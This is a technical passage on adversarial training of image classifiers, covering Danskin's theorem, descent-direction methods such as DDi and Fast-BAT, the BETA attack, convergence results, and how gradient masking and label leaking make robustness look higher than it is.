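The implicit term is zero. With a per-pixel limit, each pixel falls into one of two cases. If its change is strictly inside the limit, the loss must be flat in that pixel, or the attacker could raise the loss by changing it. If its change is at the limit and the loss would still rise beyond it, a small change in the weights won't reverse that slope, so the pixel stays at the limit. In both cases, the slope multiplied by the pixel's movement is zero. With a limit on straight-line distance, the perturbation can move along the surface of a sphere, but it moves at right angles to the gradient and so leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

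Logistic regression allows an exact check because its worst-case loss has a formula. With weights w = (1, −0.4), input x = (1, 0.5), label +1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the margin after the attack is w·x − 0.5‖w‖₁. Its derivative is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to the first weight and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with respect to the second, where the 0.5 is added because that weight is negative. These derivatives equal the coordinates of the perturbed input, (0.5, 1), so treating that input as fixed data gives the exact gradient of the worst-case loss.

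The theorem describes the gradient only at the current weights. Each update moves the weights a finite distance, so the program has to compute the attack again afterward, even when the theorem's conditions hold exactly.

### Which premises real networks break

Danskin's theorem requires a smooth loss, an exact maximum and a unique maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the first two conditions do not hold for their networks.

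Most image networks are not smooth because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. This creates a kink at zero, where the slope jumps. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several signals, causes similar kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training will never land on one in practice.

That seems right for the weights. It is less convincing for the perturbation, because an attacker looks for a maximum instead of drawing a point at random, and a maximum can sit exactly on a kink. In a made-up example with one weight θ and one pixel perturbed by δ, the loss is −|δ − θ|. The attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which is the kink. The worst-case loss is therefore zero for every θ within the budget, so its true slope is also zero. An attack that stops just to one side of the kink gives a slope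 of 1 or −1.

PGD finds a local maximum at best, so it does not meet the theorem's requirement of an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues propose applying the theorem only to the part of the budget in which the perturbation found by PGD is the worst one. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that part. This is a much weaker result, because the attacker is not confined to it, and the relevant part differs between images and between training steps.

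*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, and justifies the method by its practical results. How inexact the attack is must depend on the problem. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiment, ten-step PGD fell far short of the worst case.

Whether the worst perturbation is unique is harder to judge. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, the runs ended far apart with similar losses. Cevher, in a talk titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows the same pattern and concludes that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. Similar losses don't establish an exact tie, which would be a coincidence if the weights were chosen at random. But training pushes the weights towards ties, because it lowers the loss from the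 worst perturbation until some other perturbation is just as bad.

### A step that makes things worse

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The counterexample disproves a corollary to Danskin's theorem in which Mądry and colleagues claimed that a small step against any such gradient, if it is not zero, lowers the worst-case loss.

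A very small example is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that a classifier has two weights, a and b, and the attacker has two perturbations, which cause losses of 2a + b and −a + b. The worst-case loss is

f(a, b) = max(2a + b, −a + b)

At (0, 0) both perturbations give a loss of zero. The gradient is (2, 1) for the first perturbation and (−1, 1) for the second. The table gives the losses after a step of size t.

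| Step from (0, 0) | 2a + b | −a + b | Worst case f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against (2, 1), to (−2t, −t) | −5t | t | t |
| Against (−1, 1), to (t, −t) | t | −2t | t |
| Along (0, −1), to (0, −t) | −t | −t | −t |

A step against either gradient lowers the loss on one perturbation and raises it on the other, so the worst-case loss rises for every positive step size t. Some other step does lower the worst-case loss, but neither gradient gives its direction.

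The mistake in the corollary's proof is easy to miss. When several perturbations tie, Danskin's theorem still gives the rate at which φ starts to change as the weights move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over the tied δ of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

Mądry and colleagues set h equal to one of the gradients. φ then rises in that direction at a rate of at least the gradient's squared length, and they concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. This is true for a smooth function, but not always at a corner. In the example, f rises at a rate of 5 along (2, 1), but along (−2, −1) its rate is the larger of −5 and 1, so it rises there too.

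Cevher's (2023) lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* illustrates the point with the maximum of xδ for δ between −1 and 1, which is |x|. At x = 0, |x| increases in both directions, although the gradient of xδ with respect to x is not zero when δ = 1. This case is milder than the one in the table because x = 0 is already the minimum.

### Why training can survive this

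In the two-weight example, f rises after the first update but falls over the next two. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first update using the perturbation whose gradient is (2, 1) moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1) and raises f from 0 to 0.1. A fresh attack at these weights finds the other perturbation, so the second update uses the gradient (−1, 1) and moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2), where f is −0.1. That perturbation is still the worse of the two, so the third update uses it again and brings the weights to (0, −0.3) and f to −0.3. Three steps of length 0.1 along the good direction, (0, −1), would have ended at the same place.

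If the program had kept using the first perturbation, three updates would have taken the weights to (−0.6, −0.3) and f to 0.3. Recomputing the attack from the current weights corrects the bad step.

Single update steps can raise the loss even when the function being minimised is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, whether smooth or made of flat pieces. If the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, the gradient computed at any one maximiser is a subgradient. Subgradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate approach the minimum, if there is one, even though single steps may go up. The worst-case loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so this standard result does not carry over, but it does suggest that an occasional rise in the loss is a weak reason to expect training to fail.

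Near ties can cause the same problem as exact ties. At (0.01, 0), f is 0.02 and the first perturbation is the only maximiser, so Danskin's theorem applies. Any learning rate below 0.03 lowers f, but a learning rate of 0.1 overshoots the tie and raises f to 0.09. Having a unique maximiser therefore matters less than having the same maximiser throughout the update.

The best evidence that the ordinary update works comes from Mądry and colleagues, who saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate. That would fit with large steps overshooting near ties, though such drops also occur in ordinary training. The curves record the loss that PGD found, which may be lower than the true worst case, so they could also fall because the network made PGD less effective.

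### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose an update called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which accounts for ties by computing several perturbations of the same image and combining their gradients.

By the theorem, the tied gradients can be combined by taking their shortest weighted average, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If this average is not zero, a small step against it lowers the loss for every tied perturbation, and no other direction lowers the worst-case loss faster. In the two-weight example, the shortest average is (0, 1), which is one third of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (−1, 1), and stepping against it is the good step in the table. If the shortest average is zero, no direction gives a first-order improvement.

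Each image now needs several attacks instead of one, and a handful of perturbations may still leave out others that are equally harmful. The benefit also appears in a fairly narrow setting. On CIFAR-10, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that robustness rises faster early in training, and that training is more stable, than with PGD for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. Ordinary PGD training still gives better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the usual design. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher, a co-author, remarks in his 2023 lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

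*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives another reason for caution. It tests DDi and other training methods on text classifiers, using film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Under one of the four attacks, the DDi classifier seemed to keep 66.7% accuracy, but its predictions were extremely overconfident, which disrupted the attack's search. The researchers divided the classifier's scores by a constant fitted on separate data, ran the attack on this rescaled version, and tried the resulting examples on the original. Accuracy fell to 22.9%, against 21.1% for a classifier with no adversarial training. A PGD-trained classifier fell almost as far, from 67.0% to 25.7%, so the problem was not specific to DDi. Still, a better descent direction did not by itself produce a more robust classifier in this test.

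### Updates that anticipate the attack

The weight update treats each perturbation as fixed. One could instead keep the implicit term, which accounts for how the attack will respond to the update. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014. They replaced FGSM with perturbations that have useful derivatives, namely small rotations and multiples of the gradient, and differentiated through them during training. The regularising effect was much weaker than with FGSM. They suggested that these adversarial examples might be easier to classify, in which case the result is little evidence about whether anticipating the attack helps.

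Fast-BAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is a later attempt. They describe adversarial training as a bi-level problem, an optimisation with another one nested inside it, in which the attacker and the defender may have different objectives. The attack takes one step along the gradient, without the sign function, from a starting point z:

δ* = P( z + (1/λ) · ∇δL(θ, x + z, y) )

P clips the result to the budget and the valid pixel range, and 1/λ is the step size. This perturbation changes smoothly with the weights except where clipping starts or stops, so its implicit gradient is no longer zero.

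An exact formula would need second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a matrix inverse. Zhang and colleagues set those second derivatives to zero, on the ground that ReLU networks are close to linear in pieces. If the attacker maximises the training loss, the update becomes

θ ← θ − α₁ · ∇θL − (α₂/λ) · M · g

where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, set to zero for every pixel that clipping holds in place, and M contains the mixed second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the pixel gradients change with the weights. They choose α₂/λ = 0.1 · α₁, so the correction has a fairly small coefficient.

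M · g is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of half the squared length of g, so the correction makes the loss less steep in the pixels the attacker could still move. It resembles the penalty on pixel gradients that FGSM training adds, to a first approximation, but it leaves out the pixels already at their limit.

Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-BAT with three other quick methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network. Fast-AT uses a one-step attack with a random start. Fast-AT-GA adds a penalty that keeps the pixel gradients at nearby points aligned. PGD-2 takes two attack steps. The table gives average percentages over ten runs. Each network had the same perturbation budget in training and testing. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

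| Method | Clean, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | PGD, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.4 | 45.5 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 21.8 | 12.5 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.7 | 47.3 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| PGD-2 | 82.0 | 44.6 | 41.7 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 27.7 | 18.8 |

Fast-BAT has the highest robust accuracy in every column. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower than PGD-2's at the smaller budget and no lower at the larger one. Fast-AT does badly at ε = 16 because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur in training with a one-step attack. Fast-BAT took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 23 for Fast-AT and 75 for Fast-AT-GA.

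It is hard to tell how much of this comes from anticipating the attack. Fast-BAT also drops the sign function, and its best version takes a preliminary gradient step to choose the starting point z, so it computes two gradients for the attack. That makes PGD-2 the fairest comparison, but the two methods still differ in the form of the attack as well as in the implicit term. On a wider network at ε = 16, Fast-BAT's accuracy under PGD was two points higher than PGD-2's, but its clean accuracy was four points lower, which looks more like a trade-off than an improvement.

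The approximation seems harmless. When Zhang and colleagues restored the second derivatives, accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 rose from 48.8% to 49.1%, and each pass through the data took about a third longer.

### Should both sides use the same loss?

All the theory so far assumes that the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower. Robey, Pappas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that this assumption is a mistake.

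The attacker and the defender both care about whether the classifier is wrong, but this error is either 0 or 1 for each input and has no useful gradient, so they use cross-entropy instead. A suitably scaled cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so a defender who lowers it also limits the error. An attacker who raises it doesn't necessarily raise the error, because an upper limit can increase while the error stays the same.

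The paper's example compares two outputs that an attacker might be able to cause. It describes them as logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, but calculates the loss as though they were already probabilities. With ten labels, the first output might give 0.11 to the correct label, 0.09 to another and 0.10 to each of the rest, so the classifier is barely right and the loss is 2.21. The second output gives 0.49 to the correct label and 0.51 to another, which makes the classifier wrong even though the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first output and so misses a successful attack. The gap grows with more labels, because the loss on a correctly classified input can come close to log K, where K is the number of labels.

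The problem can arise only with three or more labels. With two, the cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls, so the perturbation with the highest loss is also the one most likely to cause an error. This is why the problem did not arise in logistic regression.

Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they claim that using cross-entropy voids all guarantees on the robustness of the trained classifier. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, so the average worst-case loss, divided by log 2, is still an upper limit on the error rate under the strongest possible attack. If training could bring this limit close to zero, the classifier would be robust. The example does show that the limit may be very loose, and that the perturbation used for training may not cause a misclassification.

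Their alternative attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". Write f(x)ⱼ for the score of label j. For every wrong label j, BETA searches for the perturbation that maximises

f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ

which is how far the wrong label's score exceeds that of the correct label y. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest value. If the true maximum is positive, that perturbation is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no perturbation within the budget can push a wrong label ahead of the correct one. Maximising this quantity is therefore equivalent to maximising the error, although the search is still only a gradient method and can stop short. In training, the attacker uses these score differences while the defender goes on minimising cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

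BETA needs a separate search for each wrong label. On CIFAR-10, ten steps take 90 attack gradients per image where ten-step PGD takes ten.

Separating the losses matches the attack better to the error, but it also removes one of the reasons for treating the perturbation as fixed in the weight update. Danskin's theorem covers a defender who minimises the same function that the attacker maximises, whereas BETA's attacker maximises the score difference and its defender minimises the cross-entropy. At BETA's best perturbation, the score difference is flat in any pixel strictly inside its limit, but the cross-entropy may still have a slope there. The implicit term may therefore be nonzero, even when the maximum is exact and unique. BETA training still updates the weights on the perturbed images in the usual way.

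Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and evaluated each at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and at its last. The table below lists both results in that order, as percentages. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training attack | Clean, best / last | 40-step PGD, best / last | APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 45.9 / 39.5 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
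| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 / 81.4 | 47.8 / 42.9 | 43.3 / 41.3 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0 / 86.7 | 43.9 / 42.6 | 41.4 / 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.2 / 45.0 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 49.2 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

At the best checkpoint, networks trained with ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD are about equally robust, and the BETA-trained network has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. By the end of training, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under 40-step PGD has fallen by 6.5 points, while the BETA-trained network's has fallen by 0.2. This late fall in robust accuracy on test data is called robust overfitting, and Robey and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's use of cross-entropy.

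The evidence for that explanation is at most suggestive. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network loses only 1.7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. BETA also changes the loss, the number of searches and the variety of perturbations all at once, and any of these might slow the decline. Someone who stops training at the best checkpoint anyway gains a little clean accuracy from nine times as many attack gradients.

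BETA works well for testing finished networks. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA without restarts gave accuracies within 0.17 points of those under AutoAttack, which runs for longer. An older targeted version of APGD, also with 30 steps, did as well or very slightly better on all nine. Aiming at each wrong label in turn seems to be a good way to find errors, but these results do not show that training must do the same.

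### What convergence proofs cover

A proof that adversarial training works would have to analyze the attack and the weight update together. Existing proofs do this by restricting the network, the data or the definition of success.

Gao and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training can bring the robust training error close to zero in very wide networks with smooth activations. The required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the result doesn't apply to any realistic image network. Yi Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended the result to ReLU networks and reduced the growth in width and computation to polynomial. Both proofs cover robustness on the training data to the attack used in training. Neither shows whether that attack finds the worst perturbation, so a network trained against a weak attack could satisfy the theorem and still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

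Mianjy and Arora (2024) change the attack's loss, much as BETA does, for classification with two labels. According to Robey and colleagues, Mianjy and Arora's attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy, which makes convergence guarantees possible. If m is the margin, ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)), and reflecting it about the origin gives −log(1 + exp(m)). Both are highest where the margin is lowest, so with two labels an exact attacker would choose the same perturbation under either loss. A gradient attacker may choose differently, because ordinary cross-entropy is almost flat on an input that the classifier labels correctly with great confidence, whereas the reflected loss still has a slope close to −1 in the margin.

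Zhang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the bias of the gradients, that Fast-BAT converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of its objective is zero, or to a small neighbourhood of one. The rate is 1/√T after T weight updates, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates. A stationary point may not be a good classifier, and the objective uses Fast-BAT's simplified one-step attack instead of the full worst case. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any strong guarantee of this kind is possible for one-step training with the sign function, because that function is discontinuous.

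Even perfect minimisation of the worst-case loss might not give the lowest possible error under attack. A loss is "calibrated" if minimising it at each input also minimises the error there. Cross-entropy is calibrated in ordinary classification, but calibration under attack is less settled. Robey and colleagues recount that Bao and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, and that Awasthi and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim.

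## How the model can weaken the attack used to train it

Adversarial training measures the loss on the perturbations that its own attack finds. If the attack misses others with higher loss, the measured loss can approach zero while the classifier remains easy to fool. Florian Tramèr and colleagues argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can cause this by itself, because the attack uses the same weights that training adjusts.

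### Two ways to reach a low loss

Write δ₁(θ) for the perturbation that a one-step attack computes from the weights θ, and φ(θ) for the worst-case loss, as before. On a single image, the training loss is

L(θ, x + δ₁(θ), y) = φ(θ) − s(θ)

where s(θ) is the attack's shortfall, the gap between the loss it finds and the worst case. A change in the weights can lower the training loss by lowering φ, which makes the classifier more robust, or by raising s, which makes the attack worse. This double influence of the weights is the coupling between the classifier and the attack.

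Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a flexible enough classifier can minimise the training loss in at least two very different ways. In the robust solution, the attack comes close to the worst case, and the worst case is harmless:

L(θ, x + δ₁(θ), y) ≈ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the degenerate solution, the attack finds very little loss although harmful perturbations exist:

L(θ, x + δ₁(θ), y) ≪ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

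The program records only the left-hand side, so the training loss gives no sign of which solution it has reached.

Suppose the input is a single number and, at some weights, the loss is 0.10 on the clean input, 0.02 at +ε and 3.0 at −ε. With cross-entropy, the classifier then gives the correct label a probability of 90%, 98% and 5% respectively. The slope at the clean input points towards +ε, so FGSM moves there and reaches a loss of 0.02, which is lower than with no attack. The harmful perturbation is −ε, where the loss is 3.0, so the shortfall is 2.98.

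Each update is computed with the perturbation held fixed, so no single update is directed at weakening the attack. But once the weights reach a degenerate solution, very little moves them away from it. With cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its correct label's score has magnitude one minus that label's probability. The attack never produces the input at −ε, where this magnitude would be 0.95, so the model trains on the input at +ε, where it is only 0.02.

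Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which an AI system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

### A network that resisted one step but not twenty

The best-known case is an Inception v3 network (a standard design for image classification) that Kurakin and colleagues trained on ImageNet. They trained it against an attack that takes one step towards the least likely label, then tested it against that attack and two multi-step attacks. At a budget of 16 out of 255, the multi-step attacks took 20 steps of size 1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

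| Test attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards least likely label | Ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step, towards least likely label | Adversarial | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Many steps, towards least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Many steps, towards least likely label | Adversarial | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
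| Many steps, away from true label | Ordinary | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Many steps, away from true label | Adversarial | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The network's accuracy at ε = 16 was 73.9% under the attack used in training, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%, but 1.5% under the multi-step version of the same attack. Against the other multi-step attack, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than one trained ordinarily.

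In the second row of the table, accuracy under the one-step attack rises slightly as the budget grows. Accuracy under the worst perturbation cannot rise, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 16. The one-step attack must therefore have missed perturbations at the larger budgets that would have fooled the classifier.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that resisting multi-step attacks might require much larger networks, but they thought their network would be fairly safe from transfer attacks. Only 9% to 15% of the multi-step perturbations towards the least likely label that fooled one ordinary network also fooled another, compared with 47% to 59% of FGSM perturbations. One-step perturbations therefore seemed to be the main danger from transfer, and their network resisted the ones they computed from its own weights.

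### When the attack reveals the label

A one-step attack can also make a classifier seem more robust than it is, for a simpler reason. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of images that FGSM had attacked with a budget of 16. They attribute this to label leaking, in which the network learns to use information about the true label that the perturbation contains because FGSM computes its gradient from that label.

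Logistic regression shows how much information about the label an FGSM perturbation can contain. With weights of 1 and −0.4 and a budget of 0.5, FGSM adds (−0.5, 0.5) to every input labelled +1 and (0.5, −0.5) to every input labelled −1. Logistic regression is too simple to exploit this, but a deep network that could recognise the two patterns could determine the label from them alone.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. They found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images for the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak.

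Keeping the true label out of the attack removes this effect. A network trained and tested with one step towards the least likely label scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones at ε = 16. Stepping towards a random label worked about equally well. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder for the network to recognise.

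Label leaking cannot explain the 73.9% in the table, because the attack that produced it did not use the true label. It computed each perturbation from only the image and the weights, so the perturbation added no information about the correct answer.

### What had happened to the gradients

Tramèr and colleagues tested the one-step attack on the same network by comparing the loss it found on 1,000 test images with the loss found by a multi-step attack. The one-step attack was already a poor approximation on an ordinary Inception v3, where it reached 19% of the multi-step loss on average. On the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. (They write that the attack gets "within 19% of the optimum loss", but they treat the drop to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares of the best loss found.) The multi-step attack may also have missed the worst case, so the true shares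 could be lower still.

They also compared the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss around the clean images was steeper than before. This rules out the possibility that the attack was weak because the loss had become flat there, which would have been a good sign. Although steeper, the slope had become less reliable for finding where the loss was high.

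Next, Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on five networks and tried each set on all five. The networks were Inception v4, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 (IRv2) with ordinary training, and adversarially trained versions of the last two. Each row of the table gives the error rates, in percent, of one network at a budget of 16.

| Network under attack | From v4 | From v3 | From v3, adversarial | From IRv2 | From IRv2, adversarial |
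|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 60.2 | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| v3 | 43.8 | 69.6 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| v3, adversarial | 36.3 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| IRv2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
| IRv2, adversarial | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 21.4 |

Perturbations computed from a network's own weights are the most harmful to each ordinary network but the least harmful to each adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. Perturbations computed from its own gradients add 4.6 percentage points to that error rate, while those from any of the other four networks add 13 to 14. So the network was more exposed to transfer attacks than Kurakin and colleagues had expected.

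The adversarially trained networks also produce weaker perturbations against other targets. Ordinary v3 has an error rate of 22.0% on clean inputs. Perturbations from the other two ordinary networks raise that rate to between 42% and 44%, while perturbations from the adversarially trained networks raise it to between 35% and 36%. Adversarial training therefore made the attack weaker in general, though it still does substantial harm.

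If the misleading slope exists only very near the clean image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a random first step of size α:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient of the loss at x′)

The attack still computes only one gradient. With α set to half the budget and the gradient step aimed at the least likely label, it raised the error rate of the adversarially trained v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, and that of ordinary v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%. An attack that took two gradient steps from the clean image reached 58.3% on the adversarially trained v3, so a random first step worked better there than one along the gradient. On the adversarially trained IRv2, the attack with two gradient steps was stronger, producing an error rate of 41.6% compared with 37.5% for the attack with a random first step.

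Training on this randomised attack did not solve the problem. A small MNIST network trained that way classified over 90% of images correctly under the randomised attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Telling robustness from its imitations

A robust classifier withstands every perturbation within the budget. A classifier that has memorised the attack's pattern, as in label leaking, recognises perturbations that may still fool other networks. In gradient masking, the classifier's gradients lead an attack to ineffective perturbations even though harmful ones still exist.

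One way to detect memorisation is to run the attack again without the true label and check whether accuracy falls. Another is to test the perturbations on an ordinary network. If they are still fully effective there, the classifier has learned to recognise them. If they have become weak everywhere, as they partly had on ImageNet, the gradients have become less useful.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a designer builds in, for example with a preprocessing step that has no useful derivative, as distinct from masking that a network learns. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

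They also list five signs of masked gradients. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, checks its network for all five on CIFAR-10.

| Sign of masking | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step one | Accuracy was 76.8% under one PGD step and 44.8% under 40 |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Accuracy was 70.1% under PGD examples from another network and 44.8% under its own |
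| An attack with an enormous budget sometimes fails | Accuracy fell to 0% |
| Random sampling succeeds where the gradient attack failed | 100,000 random points within the budget gave no adversarial example |
| A larger budget does not help the attack | Accuracy fell from 44.8% to 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1% as the budget doubled from 8 to 64 |

The network shows none of the signs of masking, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.4%. Passing the checks makes severe masking unlikely, but does not guarantee that the PGD figure is exact.

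The checks can also miss real masking. Multi-step attacks on the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues were far stronger than one-step attacks, so the first sign was absent. The problem shows up only in how the one-step attack behaves; for instance, it does not improve with a larger budget. Masking depends on the attack, and gradients that are misleading for one large step may still be useful for twenty small ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and criticizes checklists for revealing little about the shape of the loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey, finds that no single procedure yet covers every kind of system.

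Another common check is to lengthen the attack until accuracy stops falling. In *MemLoss* (2025), accuracy under PGD fell from 52.23% with 40 steps to 52.10% with 500, and stayed there with 1,000. As with random restarts, this shows that the attack had converged, but not that it had found the worst perturbations.

Smooth gradients do not guarantee robustness either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and similar gradient alignment from step to step. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished them much better.

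### Does a stronger training attack solve the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues name a stronger training attack as one solution, though it requires a lot of computation. Their own remedy takes some perturbations from other, fixed networks. A multi-step attack is less affected by one misleading slope, but its success also depends on where it starts. In the one-number example, an attack that takes small steps from the clean input climbs a slight rise on the way to +ε and stops at the top. To find the loss of 3.0, it has to start far enough towards −ε.

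Much of the evidence supports this solution. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD restarts reached similar losses on their PGD-trained networks, and Athalye and colleagues later found no obfuscated gradients in those networks. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compared FGSM and PGD losses while training on CIFAR-10. The two losses started close and ended far apart with FGSM training, but stayed close throughout PGD training.

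Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, varied the number of steps directly. They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line approximation within the budget:

γ = max over δ of | L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − g · δ |

Here g is the pixel gradient at the clean image. The straight-line approximation predicts a highest loss of L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The true worst case exceeds this prediction by at most γ, and the loss FGSM finds falls below it by at most γ. FGSM therefore falls short of the true worst case by at most 2γ, so a small γ rules out serious masking. In the one-number example, γ is more than 2.9.

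On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, their results change abruptly between two and four steps. They measured robust accuracy with a strong attack that targets each wrong label in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Approximate size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | 0.1 |

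The number of steps needed varies between experiments. Two steps at the same budget were enough for substantial robustness in the Fast-BAT comparison, but ten were too few in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiment.

Qin and colleagues suspect that some masking remains even after standard multi-step training. One of their networks scored 55.3% under an attack with a single search and 49.8% under an attack that tries every incorrect label. This gap is weak evidence of masking, because the first attack may have targeted a label that was harder to reach.

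MNIST provides clearer cases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained a network against PGD with a per-pixel limit, then attacked it with a limit on straight-line distance. Under that limit, the network kept 92.8% accuracy against ordinary PGD but none against an attack that averages the gradient over random points around the current image, which helps where the loss is flat. Their conclusion that multi-step training also ends in the degenerate solution goes too far, because the network had never trained against a straight-line limit. Under the per-pixel limit, it still scored 91.3% against the new attack. They did not see the same effect on CIFAR-10.

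Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the mechanism. Their MNIST network, also trained with a per-pixel limit of 0.3, scored 78.1% under PGD with a straight-line limit, but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the predicted labels and no gradients. Its first layer contained filters that output zero for any pixel below 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black (zero), and the per-pixel attack used in training cannot raise them above 0.3, so the network's robustness to that attack is real. A straight-line limit of 2 allows an attack to raise 25 black pixels to 0.4, which activates the filters. But the filters have zero slope at a black pixel, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to raise.

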